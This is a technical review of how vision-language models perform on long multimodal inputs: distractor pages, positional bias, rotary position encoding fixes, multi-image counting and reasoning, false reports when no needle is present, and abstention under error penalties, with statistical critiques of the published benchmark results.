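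The published robustness scores depend on how much accuracy fell on the same questions, so they allow a rough correction. If GPT-5's losses were spread evenly over the added pages, it scored about 88% on those 88 questions with only the relevant pages and lost about 22 points when the others were added. This means the decline is real and slightly larger than the table suggests. But with only 88 questions, the final score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the results are too imprecise to rank GPT-5 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

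Length, content or both could still explain this decline. Pages from the same exam have the same layout and similar numbering, and Yu and Zhang report that models often located the wrong question. To test the effect of content, they replaced the extra pages with pages from exams in other subjects or from DocVQA, a collection of ordinary documents. They held length constant by keeping the number and size of the pages the same. The unrelated pages misled the models less, which agrees with the black-image result on much longer inputs.

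### A theory of contamination by layers

Yu and Zhang also propose a theory of why extra pages do harm. Each layer of a model mixes information from many tokens into each token's vector. They define purity, η, as the proportion of the vector that comes from relevant tokens. With M relevant tokens, N irrelevant ones and x = N/M, their formula for one layer is

η = b / (b + (λ/δ) × (x + x²))

Here b is larger when a token carries over more of its vector from the previous layer. The constants δ and λ account for the model's tendency to attend more to relevant tokens than to irrelevant ones. Adding irrelevant tokens increases x, which lowers the purity.

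The next layer mixes vectors that are already impure. According to the theory, this multiplies purity by η again, so purity after L layers is η^L. Even if η is 0.99, purity falls to 75% after 28 layers and 45% after 80.

This exponential decline depends on η being the same in every layer, which is unlikely. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an addition of a given size has less effect as the total grows. Suppose that every layer adds as much as the token's vector contained at the start, and that distractors supply 10% of each addition. Purity after the first layer is 95%. After 28 layers, it would fall to 24% with a constant η, but only to 74% if the total grows. The knockouts in Qwen2.5-VL also suggest that layers differ, since cutting distractors off from the text repaired far more answers in the middle layers than in the late ones.

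The derivation also assumes that all relevant tokens become equally impure, although distractors cannot alter the tokens of a needle placed before them. The theory does not allow for a later layer filtering out irrelevant information. Distractor content in a token's vector does no harm if it lies in a direction that later layers do not use.

The formula's main weakness on the question of length against content is that it represents content through δ and λ, which Yu and Zhang did not measure. They acknowledge that irrelevant images must resemble the relevant ones to attract much attention. Black images and real distractors have the same N and M, yet their effects differed by a factor of four in Huynh and colleagues' test. The formula can account for this only if its constants change. It also gives no way to convert purity into accuracy, so the fall in exam scores is consistent with the theory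 but also with nearly any other explanation of distraction.

### Do larger models resist better?

Yu and Zhang report that extra pages hurt larger models as much as smaller ones, and sometimes more. They suggest that larger models have more layers in which contamination can build up.

This conclusion rests on Yu and Zhang's robustness score, which mostly reflects how many percentage points a model loses per added page. A model that starts lower has fewer points to lose. Suppose ten extra pages reduce one model from 80% to 72% and another from 40% to 36%. Both keep nine tenths of their accuracy, but the first scores 0.53 for robustness and the second 0.71. They chose this measure partly because it spread the models' scores more widely than the alternatives did, which does not make it a better measure of resistance to added pages.

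The results look different when the 40-page accuracy is divided by the accuracy on relevant pages. By this measure, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 44% of its accuracy and the 72B version kept 58%. Part of this gap comes from the different sets of questions. With the same rough correction as for GPT-5, the figures are about 50% and 57%. The uncertainty from the 88 questions could explain the remaining gap. For Qwen3-VL, the corrected figures are about 75% for the 8B model and 74% for the 30B model.

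Larger models thus kept about as much of their accuracy as smaller ones, or somewhat more. The evidence gives no sign that extra layers make a model more vulnerable, but it does not show that size protects a model much either. Size is a poor test of the theory because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in much more than their number of layers.

The same problem affects a comparison with plain text. When GPT-5 received text extracted from the pages instead of images, its robustness score on the longest exams rose from 61 to 71. Yu and Zhang attribute the rise to the shorter input. But extraction loses the diagrams, so GPT-5's accuracy on the relevant pages was only 46.7% in this format and had much less room to fall.

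### When the model generates the images

In *How Long Can Unified Multimodal Models Generate Images Reliably?* (March 2026), Chen, Liu and colleagues found that the number of pictures mattered more than the number of tokens in image generation. They used BAGEL, a model that handles text and generates images within one sequence, to illustrate stories with 40 pictures each. Every new picture could draw on all the earlier text and pictures.

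Image quality collapsed after 20 to 25 pictures at each of three resolutions, although the number of tokens per picture differed widely. Eventually, most outputs no longer resembled valid images. At about 150,000 tokens, a sequence of 17 large pictures was still good, while one of 30 smaller pictures had completely degraded.

The team also compared two histories of 120,000 tokens each. After one made up of text, new pictures became blurry or generic and followed the prompt less closely. After one with 22 pictures, new pictures had distorted shapes and the characters' appearance drifted. The first pattern looks like dilution and the second like interference.

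Another test placed one relevant reference picture among a growing number of distractors. The reference's share of the attention to earlier pictures fell from about 50% to about 4%. If the margin between the reference's score and the distractors' scores stayed constant, the softmax formula would produce this fall with 24 times as many distractors, so dilution may contribute here as well.

Chen and colleagues propose that each picture adds thousands of tokens, a few of which match the new picture by accident, and that softmax gives these matches a large share of the attention. By itself, this would make token count matter, because a picture with more tokens has more chances of an accidental match. The explanation fits a limit on the number of pictures only if tokens from the same picture tend to match or fail together, so that each picture counts as roughly one chance.

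Accumulated errors may also explain a limit of 20 to 25 pictures, but only in generation. BAGEL's own pictures become part of its input, so a small flaw in the tenth picture can influence the eleventh, whose flaws then influence the twelfth. This happens once per picture at any resolution. A model that answers a question about an album doesn't have this problem, because it didn't generate the photographs. Generating one new picture after 30 clean photographs would help separate the effect of a long visual history from that of accumulated errors.

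The outputs also differ. A model needs very little information from the album to answer "yes" or "no", and a slight influence from the wrong photograph may not change its answer. Generating a picture requires the model to set the colour and texture of every region, so even a small influence from an earlier picture can leave a visible flaw.

The limit of 20 to 25 pictures does not apply to answering questions. GPT-5 answered about two thirds of the questions on exams averaging 37 pages, and Qwen3-VL-235B almost always found a conspicuous frame in a two-hour video.

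## Where the needle sits in the input

A model has a positional bias if its accuracy changes when only the needle's position changes. To measure this bias, a tester asks the same question about the same hundred photographs and moves only the needle, a picture of a truck, for example from first place to 50th and then to last.

### Moving the needle

Wu and colleagues ran this test in 2024 on the single-needle questions of *Visual Haystacks*. Accuracy dropped by up to 25% when the needle was away from a model's best position, and that position differed between models. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the needle near the start. GPT-4o did worst with it in the middle, like the text models described as "lost in the middle". In sets of up to five photographs, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3-vision and InternVL2 did best when the needle came last, right before the question. In larger sets, Qwen2-VL did better with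 the needle near the start, while the other open models still did better with it near the end. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data causes these position effects, but did not test this.

For MMLONGBENCH in 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on newer models, placing each needle at six evenly spaced depths. The table shows accuracy in per cent on single-needle *Visual Haystacks* questions, where guessing scores 50%. The Claude row stops at 32K tokens because Claude accepted only 100 images at the time.

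| Model | Input | First | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | Last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 128K | 68 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 62 | 66 | 64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128K | 71 | 67 | 57 | 62 | 56 | 64 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 128K | 77 | 61 | 63 | 54 | 63 | 53 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 64K | 58 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 64 | 54 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32K | 55 | 57 | 55 | 56 | 55 | 66 | 57 |

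The score at each depth comes from 100 questions, so it has a standard error of about 5 points. Even if position made no difference, the best and worst of six independent scores would differ by about 12 points on average. The chance differences should be somewhat smaller here because the same questions recur at each depth. GPT-4o's 8-point range is therefore no evidence of a position bias, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 15-point range is weak evidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's 24-point range is hard to explain by chance.

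Claude's higher accuracy when the needle was the last photograph is also convincing, because it appeared at all three lengths Wang and colleagues could test. At 8K and 16K tokens, Claude scored 66% or 67% with the needle last and 54% to 56% with it anywhere else. Corrected for guessing, its success rate was about three times as high in the last position as in the others.

### When the answer is itself a position

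The largest positional bias appears in a task where the model must give the number of the picture that fits a caption. A preference for certain numbers can directly affect scores on this task, unlike on *Visual Haystacks*, which asks for a yes or a no. *Logit-Attention Divergence* gave an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model eight pictures and rotated their order so that the target appeared in every position. The model was right 98.87% of the time when the target was seventh and never when it was fourth.

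The first figure is weak evidence of skill, because the model picked number seven in 49% of all trials. If the target appeared equally often in each position, the model picked seven in about 42% of the trials where the target was elsewhere.

The testers also examined the model's attention in five trials where the target was the fourth picture. The final token's attention to the images peaked at that picture, but the model gave the highest score to the answer "3". Five trials are very few, but they suggest that a model can locate a picture and still report the wrong number. A tester could label the pictures with shuffled letters and ask for the target's letter, to separate a preference for a position from a preference for a numeral.

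### What an average over positions hides

Most benchmarks shuffle the images and report one average. Suppose two models each score 80% on questions about an album of a hundred photographs. Model A scores 80% wherever the truck picture is. Model B scores 87.5% on eighty of the positions but only guesses, at 50%, when the picture is between the 41st and the 60th:

(80 × 87.5 + 20 × 50) / 100 = 80

Model A's errors are spread across the album. Model B does no better than chance when the truck picture is in any of twenty particular positions, including the 50th.

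A test at only a few depths can also miss positions where the model does poorly. In an album of 500 photographs, six evenly spaced depths are about 100 photographs apart. Reporting the worst position as well as the average would help, but the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If accuracy were the same at all six depths and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the lowest score would be about 6 points below the true accuracy on average, so a tester should check an apparent weak spot with new questions.

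### Is closer to the question better?

Placing a single image later in the prompt can lower accuracy, although Claude's preference for the last photograph suggests that an image is easier to use when it is near the question. *Where the Image Sits* (2026) tested four Qwen models on six datasets with the image in four positions: before all the text, just before the question, between the question and the answer options, and at the very end. Average accuracy fell each time the image moved closer to the answer.

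Moving the image from the front of the input to the end changed 21% to 36% of the answers in Qwen models and 44% to 68% in models from other families. Accuracy fell by 3.5 to 37.6 points. Image tokens at the end can attend to the question, which is an apparent advantage, but the models may have been unable to use it because their training mostly put images first.

These prompts are short, so we can't infer from the result what happens when thousands of tokens separate an image from the question. That depends on how a model represents position.

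### How rotary encoding makes attention depend on distance

The attention scores described in the first section compare a query vector with a key vector, and nothing in that comparison tells the model how far apart the two tokens are. Most current language models add this information with rotary position encoding, which works as follows:

1. The model divides each query and key vector, of length d, into pairs of numbers. Each pair can be drawn as an arrow on a flat surface.
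2. It rotates each arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed speed. Pair j has the speed θⱼ = b^(−2j/d), with j running from 0 to d/2 − 1 and b often set to 10,000.
3. It multiplies the rotated query and key as usual. If the query comes D positions after the key, pair j contributes |qⱼ| × |kⱼ| × cos(aⱼ − θⱼD), where aⱼ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation.
4. The contributions of all the pairs add up to the score, which therefore depends on the distance D and not on either position alone.

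With vectors of 128 numbers, the fastest pair of numbers makes a full turn in about six positions and the slowest in about 54,000. If all the pairs start out aligned, every cosine is 1 at a distance of zero. As the distance grows, their angles spread out and the cosines partly cancel.

*Beyond Sequential Distance* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) relies on a formula for the largest score two vectors can have at a given distance. This maximum tends to shrink as the distance grows, so the paper concludes that the encoding suppresses attention to images far behind the current token. But a lower maximum does not necessarily lower the actual score. For example, if the arrows of the slowest pair start 90 degrees apart, that pair can contribute nothing at a distance of zero and the most at about 13,600 positions. *Keep Images in Sight* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that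 distance changes the score but does not always lower it.

### Text between the image and the question

Both teams tested the effect by inserting irrelevant text between a single image and a question about it. Chen and colleagues trained their own small models, built on the language model Qwen2.5-3B, and tested them on 19 benchmarks. They then changed the position encoding so that a text token attending to an image uses the position of the first token in its own stretch of text. The encoded distance to the preceding image therefore stays the same however long that stretch gets. Text tokens still use their ordinary positions when attending to one another.

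The table shows average scores in per cent for three versions of rotary encoding. The multimodal versions give each visual token separate positions for time, height and width, and Qwen3-VL uses the interleaved one.

| Encoding | No text | 8K of text | No text, with fix | 8K of text, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.5 | 46.3 | 51.6 | 48.3 |
| Multimodal | 51.2 | 44.7 | 51.4 | 48.8 |
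| Multimodal, interleaved | 51.5 | 46.5 | 51.4 | 48.5 |

With multimodal encoding, the text lowered scores by 6.5 points without the fix and 2.6 with it. The largest gain for that version was on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in a photograph. Accuracy there with 8K of text rose from 74.5% to 85.6%. A few scores fell, including one on questions about infographics, which went from 23.6% to 21.8%. Chen and colleagues found that attention to the image still declined somewhat even with the fix, which they attribute to dilution by the added text tokens.

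The loss may have occurred because the distance was longer than any in the multimodal training, rather than because of decay with distance. That training used sequences of at most 8,192 tokens, and an image followed by 8K of text and a question exceeds that length. These results do not show which was the cause, but the fix would help in either case because it removes the distance.

### Up to 32K tokens of essays

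Xu and colleagues tested ten open models with up to 32,768 tokens of essays by Paul Graham, whose writing Kamradt also used for the text test. Their fix needs no training. A model stores the keys of tokens it has processed, and rotating a stored key by a further angle has the same effect as moving its token to a later position. The method rotates the image's keys after the model has processed the image and the essays, but before it processes the question, so that the image is as close to the question as it would be without the essays. It leaves the text keys and all the value vectors unchanged.

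The table shows scores out of 100 for models from 2025. DocVQA (scanned documents) and TextVQA (text in photographs) give partial credit, and ChartQA tests chart reading.

| Model and test | No essays | 32K of essays | 32K of essays, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 85.8 | 51.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, DocVQA | 93.5 | 52.6 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 76.6 | 17.2 | 33.4 |
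| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, TextVQA | 79.6 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
| InternVL3-2B, POPE | 79.6 | 50.0 | 63.0 |

On POPE, where guessing scores 50%, the essays left two of these models doing little better than guessing. The fix raised 97 of the 100 scores across ten models and ten tests, but it recovered only about a quarter to four fifths of the losses in the table. It added at most 0.33% to the running time of three of the four models timed, and 29% to 34% for the fourth, InternVL3-2B, which changes its rotation speeds on long inputs.

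Accuracy did not always fall steadily as the input grew longer. On ChartQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B dropped from 76.6% to 26.6% after the first 1,024 tokens of essays, then lost only about 9 more points over the next 31,000. Gradual decay with distance cannot explain this early drop, and the team did not identify the cause. At 1K and 2K tokens, the fix lowered this model's score. In another test, Qwen3-VL-8B had to find a detail in an image and look up its code in the text. It scored 72.3% with 8K tokens, 64.3% with 16K, 60.5% with 24K and 65.8% with 32K, though the final rise may be due to chance.

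Some of the lost points may have little to do with vision. With 32K of essays, InternVL3-2B scored 0% on GQA, a set of everyday visual questions, many of which need only a yes or no. Guessing alone should get some of those right, so the model probably failed to give its answers in a form that the scoring program accepted.

### Separating position from text

Adding essays changes the position of the question, but it also adds tokens that compete for attention. Xu and colleagues therefore kept all 32K tokens of text and moved some or all of them in front of the image. InternVL3-2B scored 70.6% on POPE with all the text before the image, 50.0% with all of it after the image, and 79.6% without essays. About 21 points of the 30-point drop depended on the text coming between the image and the question.

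They also changed the position numbers on short inputs without adding any text. Moving the question 8K positions later lowered InternVL3-2B's POPE score by 11.2 points, but moving the image's keys 8K positions earlier lowered it by only 0.4. Both changes create the same distance between question and image, but moving the question also separates it from the instructions before the image, which may explain the difference. On TextVQA, a 24K shift of either kind lowered the scores of all four models tested.

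Position alone can therefore lower scores, but these losses were mostly much smaller than those with real text. A LLaVA model lost about 6 points on TextVQA from either 24K shift, while the fix raised its score by 25.6 points when 32K tokens of essays were present. Competition between tokens could explain the difference, because a slightly lower attention score reduces an image's share of attention only a little when there are few other tokens, but much more when there are thousands. VAF, an earlier method that changes attention directly, did nearly as well as moving the keys. On POPE at 32K, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.0% with VAF and 63.4% with the keys moved.

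Partial corrections are another reason to doubt a simple decay with distance. Removing three quarters of the added distance, which leaves the image about 8K positions away, raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's POPE score only from 51.6% to 53.6%. Removing the last quarter raised it to 63.4%. The LLaVA model's accuracy, by contrast, rose with each reduction in distance. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may need a distance close to those common in its training data.

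The length of training sequences may matter for the same reason. Qwen2.5-VL's published training used sequences of up to 32K tokens, slightly shorter than the longest test, while Qwen3-VL's used sequences of up to 256K. With 32K tokens of essays, the three Qwen3-VL models that answer without long reasoning scored between 75% and 85% on POPE, and the two Qwen2.5-VL models scored 65% and 52%. The generations also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from these scores whether longer training sequences made the difference.

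### From one image behind text to an album

In an album, the photographs between the needle and the question may add much less distance than text does. The 256 visual tokens of a 448-pixel photograph form a 16-by-16 grid. Under the multimodal encoding that Chen and colleagues describe, the position count advances by the longer side of the grid, so each photograph adds only 16 positions. A hundred photographs span about 1,600 positions, compared with 25,600 under ordinary encoding and 32,768 for the essays. Distance is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of positional bias in albums for models with this encoding. It also does not easily explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro did best with the photographs farthest from the question.

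Chen and colleagues' fix would change little in such an album. It places the question right after the last photograph, where it already is, and leaves the first photograph as far away as before. It could help more when long text follows the last image. On the image reasoning task of MM-NIAH, whose documents mix text and images, their model kept an advantage as the documents grew, but at 64K tokens accuracy dropped sharply both with and without the fix.

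Xu and colleagues used one image per question and left questions with evidence spread over several images to later work. Moving every photograph in an album by the same amount would keep their order, but the first would still be farther from the question than the last. Moving each photograph right next to the question would give them all the same positions, and the model could have trouble telling the 50th from the 51st.

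## Several needles, and no needle

Moving the truck picture around the album changes how hard it is to find, but the album still contains exactly one truck picture. In real use, people often ask questions that depend on several pictures, such as whether every picture with a truck also shows a dog, or ask about a truck when the album has none.

### Two truck pictures instead of one

*Visual Haystacks* has a second set of 1,000 questions, each with two or three needles. Each asks either whether all the pictures with, say, a truck show a dog or whether any of them does. In the oracle condition, where the models saw only the needles, Wu and colleagues found that every model's accuracy fell sharply between one needle and two. Adding a third needle reduced accuracy much less, and for some models not at all.

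There were no distractors in this condition, so the loss must come from reading several pictures together or from combining what they show. The loss doesn't look like a fixed risk of error added with each picture, because the third needle would then have caused nearly as large a drop as the second. Wu and colleagues suspect that the models had trained mostly on questions about single images. The open models had the largest initial drop.

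The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of the spring 2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o with distractors added. It compares questions with one needle to questions with two or three. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Photographs | Gemini, one needle | Gemini, two or three | GPT-4o, one needle | GPT-4o, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 76.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 71.9 | 72.1 | 68.2 | 64.7 |
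| 20 | 68.6 | 70.2 | 65.4 | 62.0 |
| 50 | 62.8 | 66.7 | 59.7 | 58.2 |
| 100 | 57.4 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 57.8 |

With five photographs, both models scored lower when there were several needles than when there was one, but with a hundred photographs both scored higher, Gemini by almost 10 points. After a correction for guessing, Gemini found the answer to 34% of the hundred-photograph questions with several needles, compared with 15% of those with one.

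The reason is that some questions with several needles are easier. Suppose a model notices each truck picture half the time and always reads the ones it notices correctly. If the album has two truck pictures and both show a dog, the model needs to notice only one to answer whether any of them shows a dog, which happens 75% of the time. It needs to notice both to establish that all of them do, which happens 25% of the time. Wu and colleagues split their results by these two kinds of question and found the pattern they expected. An average over both kinds is therefore a poor measure of how well a model gathers scattered evidence.

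GPT-4o was the best model in the oracle condition with two or three needles, but it scored below Gemini in every haystack. Four open models scored only 58% to 59% with as few as five photographs.

### The same objects spread over more pictures

Counting is a cleaner test, because the correct answer can stay the same while the number of images containing the objects changes. In MIMIC's counting task, a model might have to count four chairs that are all in one photograph, or four chairs in four separate photographs. Only an exact count is marked correct. In the balanced version of the task, Das and colleagues put seven photographs in every set and varied how many contained the two, three or four objects to be counted.

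Accuracy fell consistently as the same objects were spread across more photographs. A LLaVA-OneVision model correctly counted four objects in four photographs only 9% of the time. Distractors can't explain this decline, because a set of seven photographs contains fewer distractors when more of the photographs are relevant.

In the unbalanced version, up to seven photographs contain the object. When seven did, accuracy approached zero even with very few distractors. That result is harder to interpret because the total number of objects also varies, and larger numbers are harder to count exactly.

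Distractors make the problem worse. When one photograph was relevant, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 79.0% with one distractor to 66.5% with 34. When two were relevant, it fell from 75.0% to 12.5% as the sets grew. Accuracy also dropped steeply when the model had to count several kinds of object at once.

Das and colleagues conclude that these models behave mainly as single-image models. A model that counted the chairs in only one of the four photographs would answer "one" and get scores like these. Larger and newer models, including LLaVA-OneVision-72B and Qwen3-VL-8B, did well when one photograph contained all the objects but also lost accuracy as the objects were spread across more photographs. But fine-tuning on multi-image questions raised the score for four objects in four photographs from 9% to 45.8%.

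### What independent errors would predict

Some loss is unavoidable when an answer depends on several pictures. If a model reads each picture correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it reads all n pictures correctly with probability pⁿ. At 95% per picture, this gives

- 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70 for seven pictures
- 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for twenty pictures

To read all twenty correctly 95% of the time, the model would need an accuracy of about 99.7% per picture.

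Real errors are rarely independent, because some albums are dark or cluttered throughout. This clustering makes a model read every picture in an album correctly more often than the formula predicts. Suppose a model reads 99% of the pictures correctly in half of all albums and 91% in the other half. Its average is still 95%, but it reads all twenty pictures correctly in 48% of albums instead of 36%.

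Interference between pictures has the opposite effect. The 95% usually comes from tests on single pictures, and accuracy on each may be lower when others are present. At 90% per picture, the model would read all twenty correctly only 12% of the time. LLaVA-OneVision's counting scores suggest such a loss. If it correctly counted the objects in each relevant photograph 66.5% of the time in the largest sets, and its errors were independent, it would score 44% with two relevant photographs, but it scored only 12.5%.

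A model may also base its whole answer on one picture. *ASTERISM* (2026) tested for this with multiple-choice questions about two to six images. Each model answered with one image visible at a time and then with all of them visible. In three models, 75% to 84% of the wrong answers given with all images visible matched an answer the model had given from a single image. When the single-image answers came from a different question with the same correct letter and the same numbers of options and images, 47% to 53% matched. Multiplying per-picture accuracies does not describe errors that come from relying on one picture, because the model is not misreading each picture separately.

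MMNeedle, the benchmark of photographs stitched into grids, includes trials in which the model has to locate two photographs in one grid. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with one needle, it located the photograph in 94.6% of two-by-two grids and 83.0% of four-by-four grids. If its errors were independent, it would find both photographs in 89% and 69% of grids in the two-needle trials, but it scored 76% and 57%.

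Most of that gap seems to come from the format of the answers. In 16% of the two-needle trials with either grid size, GPT-4o failed to give the right image number, although there was only one image. In the rest, it located both photographs 90% of the time in the smaller grids and 68% in the larger ones, almost exactly the rates expected if its errors on the two photographs were independent. The published percentages suggest about 100 trials per setting, so these figures are uncertain by several percentage points.

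### Every fact right and the answer still wrong

Even a model that reads everything correctly may combine the facts badly. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, October 2026) tests this in eight open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A model sees up to eight cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. With four or more cards, it has to choose three items that stay within cost and weight budgets, include a required colour, obey a limit on types and are all compatible with one another. Exactly one choice works. The cards appear together in one image, so the task involves little searching and tests how models combine evidence.

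Gemma-3-27B read every card correctly when shown them one at a time, but picked the valid three from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-32B also read every card correctly and scored 18.50%. Picking at random would succeed 1.8% of the time.

Even with all eight cards in the grid, Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered every question about every card correctly in 362 of 400 grids. It made a valid choice in 5.8% of those 362 and in about 5% of the 38 grids where it had misread something, so its reading errors made almost no difference to its score.

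Replacing the image with text helped most models, but Gemma-3-27B still reached only 33.50%. Dai and colleagues also described the right items to four of the models and asked for the items' labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found the items 97.50% of the time, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out which ones to choose, so finding them was a small part of the difficulty.

The same model scored 95.25% when only the rules on colour and type applied, 49.50% with only the budgets and 29.75% with only compatibility. With all the rules together, it scored 13.25%, close to the product of the three separate scores, 14%. The match may be a coincidence, because dropping rules also makes more choices valid, which makes guessing easier.

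In a second task, models had to find the cheapest route through a network, with one card for each link. The right route always had three links. Four models read all the separate cards correctly, but their accuracy on the task fell from 94–99.75% with four links to 13.25–42.50% with sixteen. The extra links are not strictly distractors, because a model has to check their costs to rule out a cheaper route.

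In both tasks, Dai and colleagues checked the facts with separate questions, so a model may have read a cost correctly when asked directly and still used the wrong cost when choosing. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal vectors from before the answer began. With eight cards, the classifiers could partly identify which items belonged to the solution but could barely predict whether the answer would be valid. Some of the relevant information was therefore present inside models that answered wrongly.

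### When the needle is missing

If every haystack contains a needle, a model isn't penalized for always naming one. In *Visual Haystacks*, for example, a question about a truck always comes with a picture of a truck. The testers even instructed the language model in the caption-based comparison system to assume that at least one image fits.

MMNeedle includes negative samples, in which the caption belongs to a photograph outside the haystack and the correct answer is −1, for no match. The table shows the percentage of these samples on which four closed models from 2024 gave any other answer. Every haystack has ten images, each holding between one and 64 photographs.

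| Model | Needle | 10 photographs | 40 | 160 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Present | 99.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o | Absent | 10.6 | 65.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Present | 97.1 | 98.8 | 96.2 | 89.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Absent | 7.8 | 45.4 | 81.2 | 82.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Present | 83.8 | 66.6 | 64.8 | 54.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Absent | 18.2 | 45.9 | 61.6 | 46.6 |
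| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Present | 83.7 | 81.6 | 58.9 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Absent | 9.4 | 32.9 | 44.0 | 12.9 |

GPT-4o reported a match in 98.7% of the 160-photograph haystacks that had none. It also had the best score for locating real needles at that size, and Wang and colleagues note that stronger models tended to make more false reports.

A model can have a low rate of false reports simply because it usually answers −1. With 640 photographs, Gemini 1.0 Pro made far fewer false reports than GPT-4o, but it also answered −1 in 82% of the trials where the needle was present. The useful measure is the difference between a model's two rows. It was 88 points for GPT-4o with ten photographs. With 640, it was below 8 points for all four models, so their answers carried almost no information about whether the needle was present.

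Some of the reports counted as false may be correct, because a short caption can fit a photograph it wasn't written for.

### Small error rates over many images

False reports would increase with the size of the haystack even if a model judged every image equally well. If it wrongly sees a truck in one picture out of a hundred, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a hundred pictures without a truck is

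1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

To keep that chance below 5%, the model could make a false alarm on only about one picture in 2,000.

The consequences are worse when trucks are rare. Suppose one album in ten contains a truck and the model always reports it. The model will also report a truck in 63% of the other albums, so only about 15% of its truck reports will be correct.

GPT-4o made false reports in 10.6% of the haystacks with ten photographs, which corresponds to a false alarm rate of about 1.1% per photograph. At that rate, it would have made false reports in 36% of the haystacks with 40 photographs, but it made them in 65.2%. It therefore seems to have judged each photograph less accurately as well, perhaps because the larger haystacks use grids.

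The object detector in *Visual Haystacks* shows how errors can add up even when photographs don't interfere with each other. With several needles, it has to accept every photograph above a confidence threshold instead of relying on its single most confident detection, so each false alarm can affect the answer. When the number of photographs rose from five to a hundred, its accuracy fell by 11 points on single-needle questions and by 16 points, from 83.3% to 66.9%, on questions with several needles. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but make the detector miss more of the objects it is looking for.

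### Declining to answer

That threshold should depend on how serious an error would be. A user looking for a holiday photograph can tolerate false alarms that would be unacceptable in a medical archive. In September 2026, Berman and Deng used ECCBench, the benchmark in their paper on memory, to test whether models adjust to the seriousness of errors.

The model receives a long stream of symbols, then a sequence of three to six symbols, and has to judge whether the sequence appeared in the stream in exactly that order. It can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". About half of the sequences did not appear, so those questions have no needle. The text streams consist of numbers. In the synthetic videos, each frame introduces one letter on one of three conveyor belts, and both the order and the belts have to match. Another part of the test uses real videos of kitchens and football, with questions such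 as whether someone opened a fridge.

The prompt states the score for each answer, and "unsure" always earns zero. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − λ(1 − c) points, so it should answer only if

c > λ / (1 + λ)

Under the lenient rule, a right answer earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 1, which makes λ one third and the threshold 25%. Under the strict rule, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, so the threshold is 80%. The prompts also state these thresholds. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer has a probability of at least 50%, so a well-calibrated model would answer everything under the lenient rule. It would answer much less under the strict rule, unless it was nearly always sure.

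Berman and Deng use these measures:

- Coverage, R, is the share of questions that the model answers.
- Accuracy on answered questions is C / R, where C is the share of all questions that it answers correctly.
- Responsiveness is the drop in coverage from the lenient rule to the strict one.
- Selectivity is the model's accuracy on the questions it still answers under the strict rule minus its accuracy on those it drops, both measured on its answers under the lenient rule.

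The table gives examples from the nine families of open models tested. The last column is the average number of points per question under the strict rule, calculated from the published coverage and accuracy. A model that never answered would score zero.

| Model and stream | Coverage, lenient | Coverage, strict | Accuracy on answered, strict | Points, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, text | 99.5% | 99.4% | 74.1% | −0.3 |
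| Qwen3-Omni, text | 39.3% | 47.4% | 87.9% | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, synthetic video | 100% | 100% | 69.2% | −0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B, synthetic video | 100% | 100% | 55.1% | −1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, real video of 64 frames | 67.0% | 60.8% | 73.8% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, real video of 64 frames | 100% | 100% | 93.8% | +0.7 |

Raising the stated penalty for errors barely changed how often the models answered. Across 47 combinations of model and stream, the largest drop in coverage was 6.2 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on real video. In 15 combinations, coverage rose with the penalty. InternVL3.5-8B answered every question about the synthetic videos but was right only 55% of the time, and it would have scored better by never answering.

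Full coverage can help a model's score. Qwen3-VL-8B gained points by answering all the questions, and 93.8% of its answers about the real videos were right. Low coverage is ambiguous because the testers counted an answer as an abstention if it was in the wrong format or ran past 8,192 tokens. Some of the models that write out long reasoning may have hit the token limit rather than declined to answer.

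Most of the models that abstained on enough questions to measure had been less accurate on those questions than on the ones they still answered. The gap was 56 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the 64-frame videos. These models therefore had some usable signal of their own uncertainty, but they abstained too rarely to benefit much from it.

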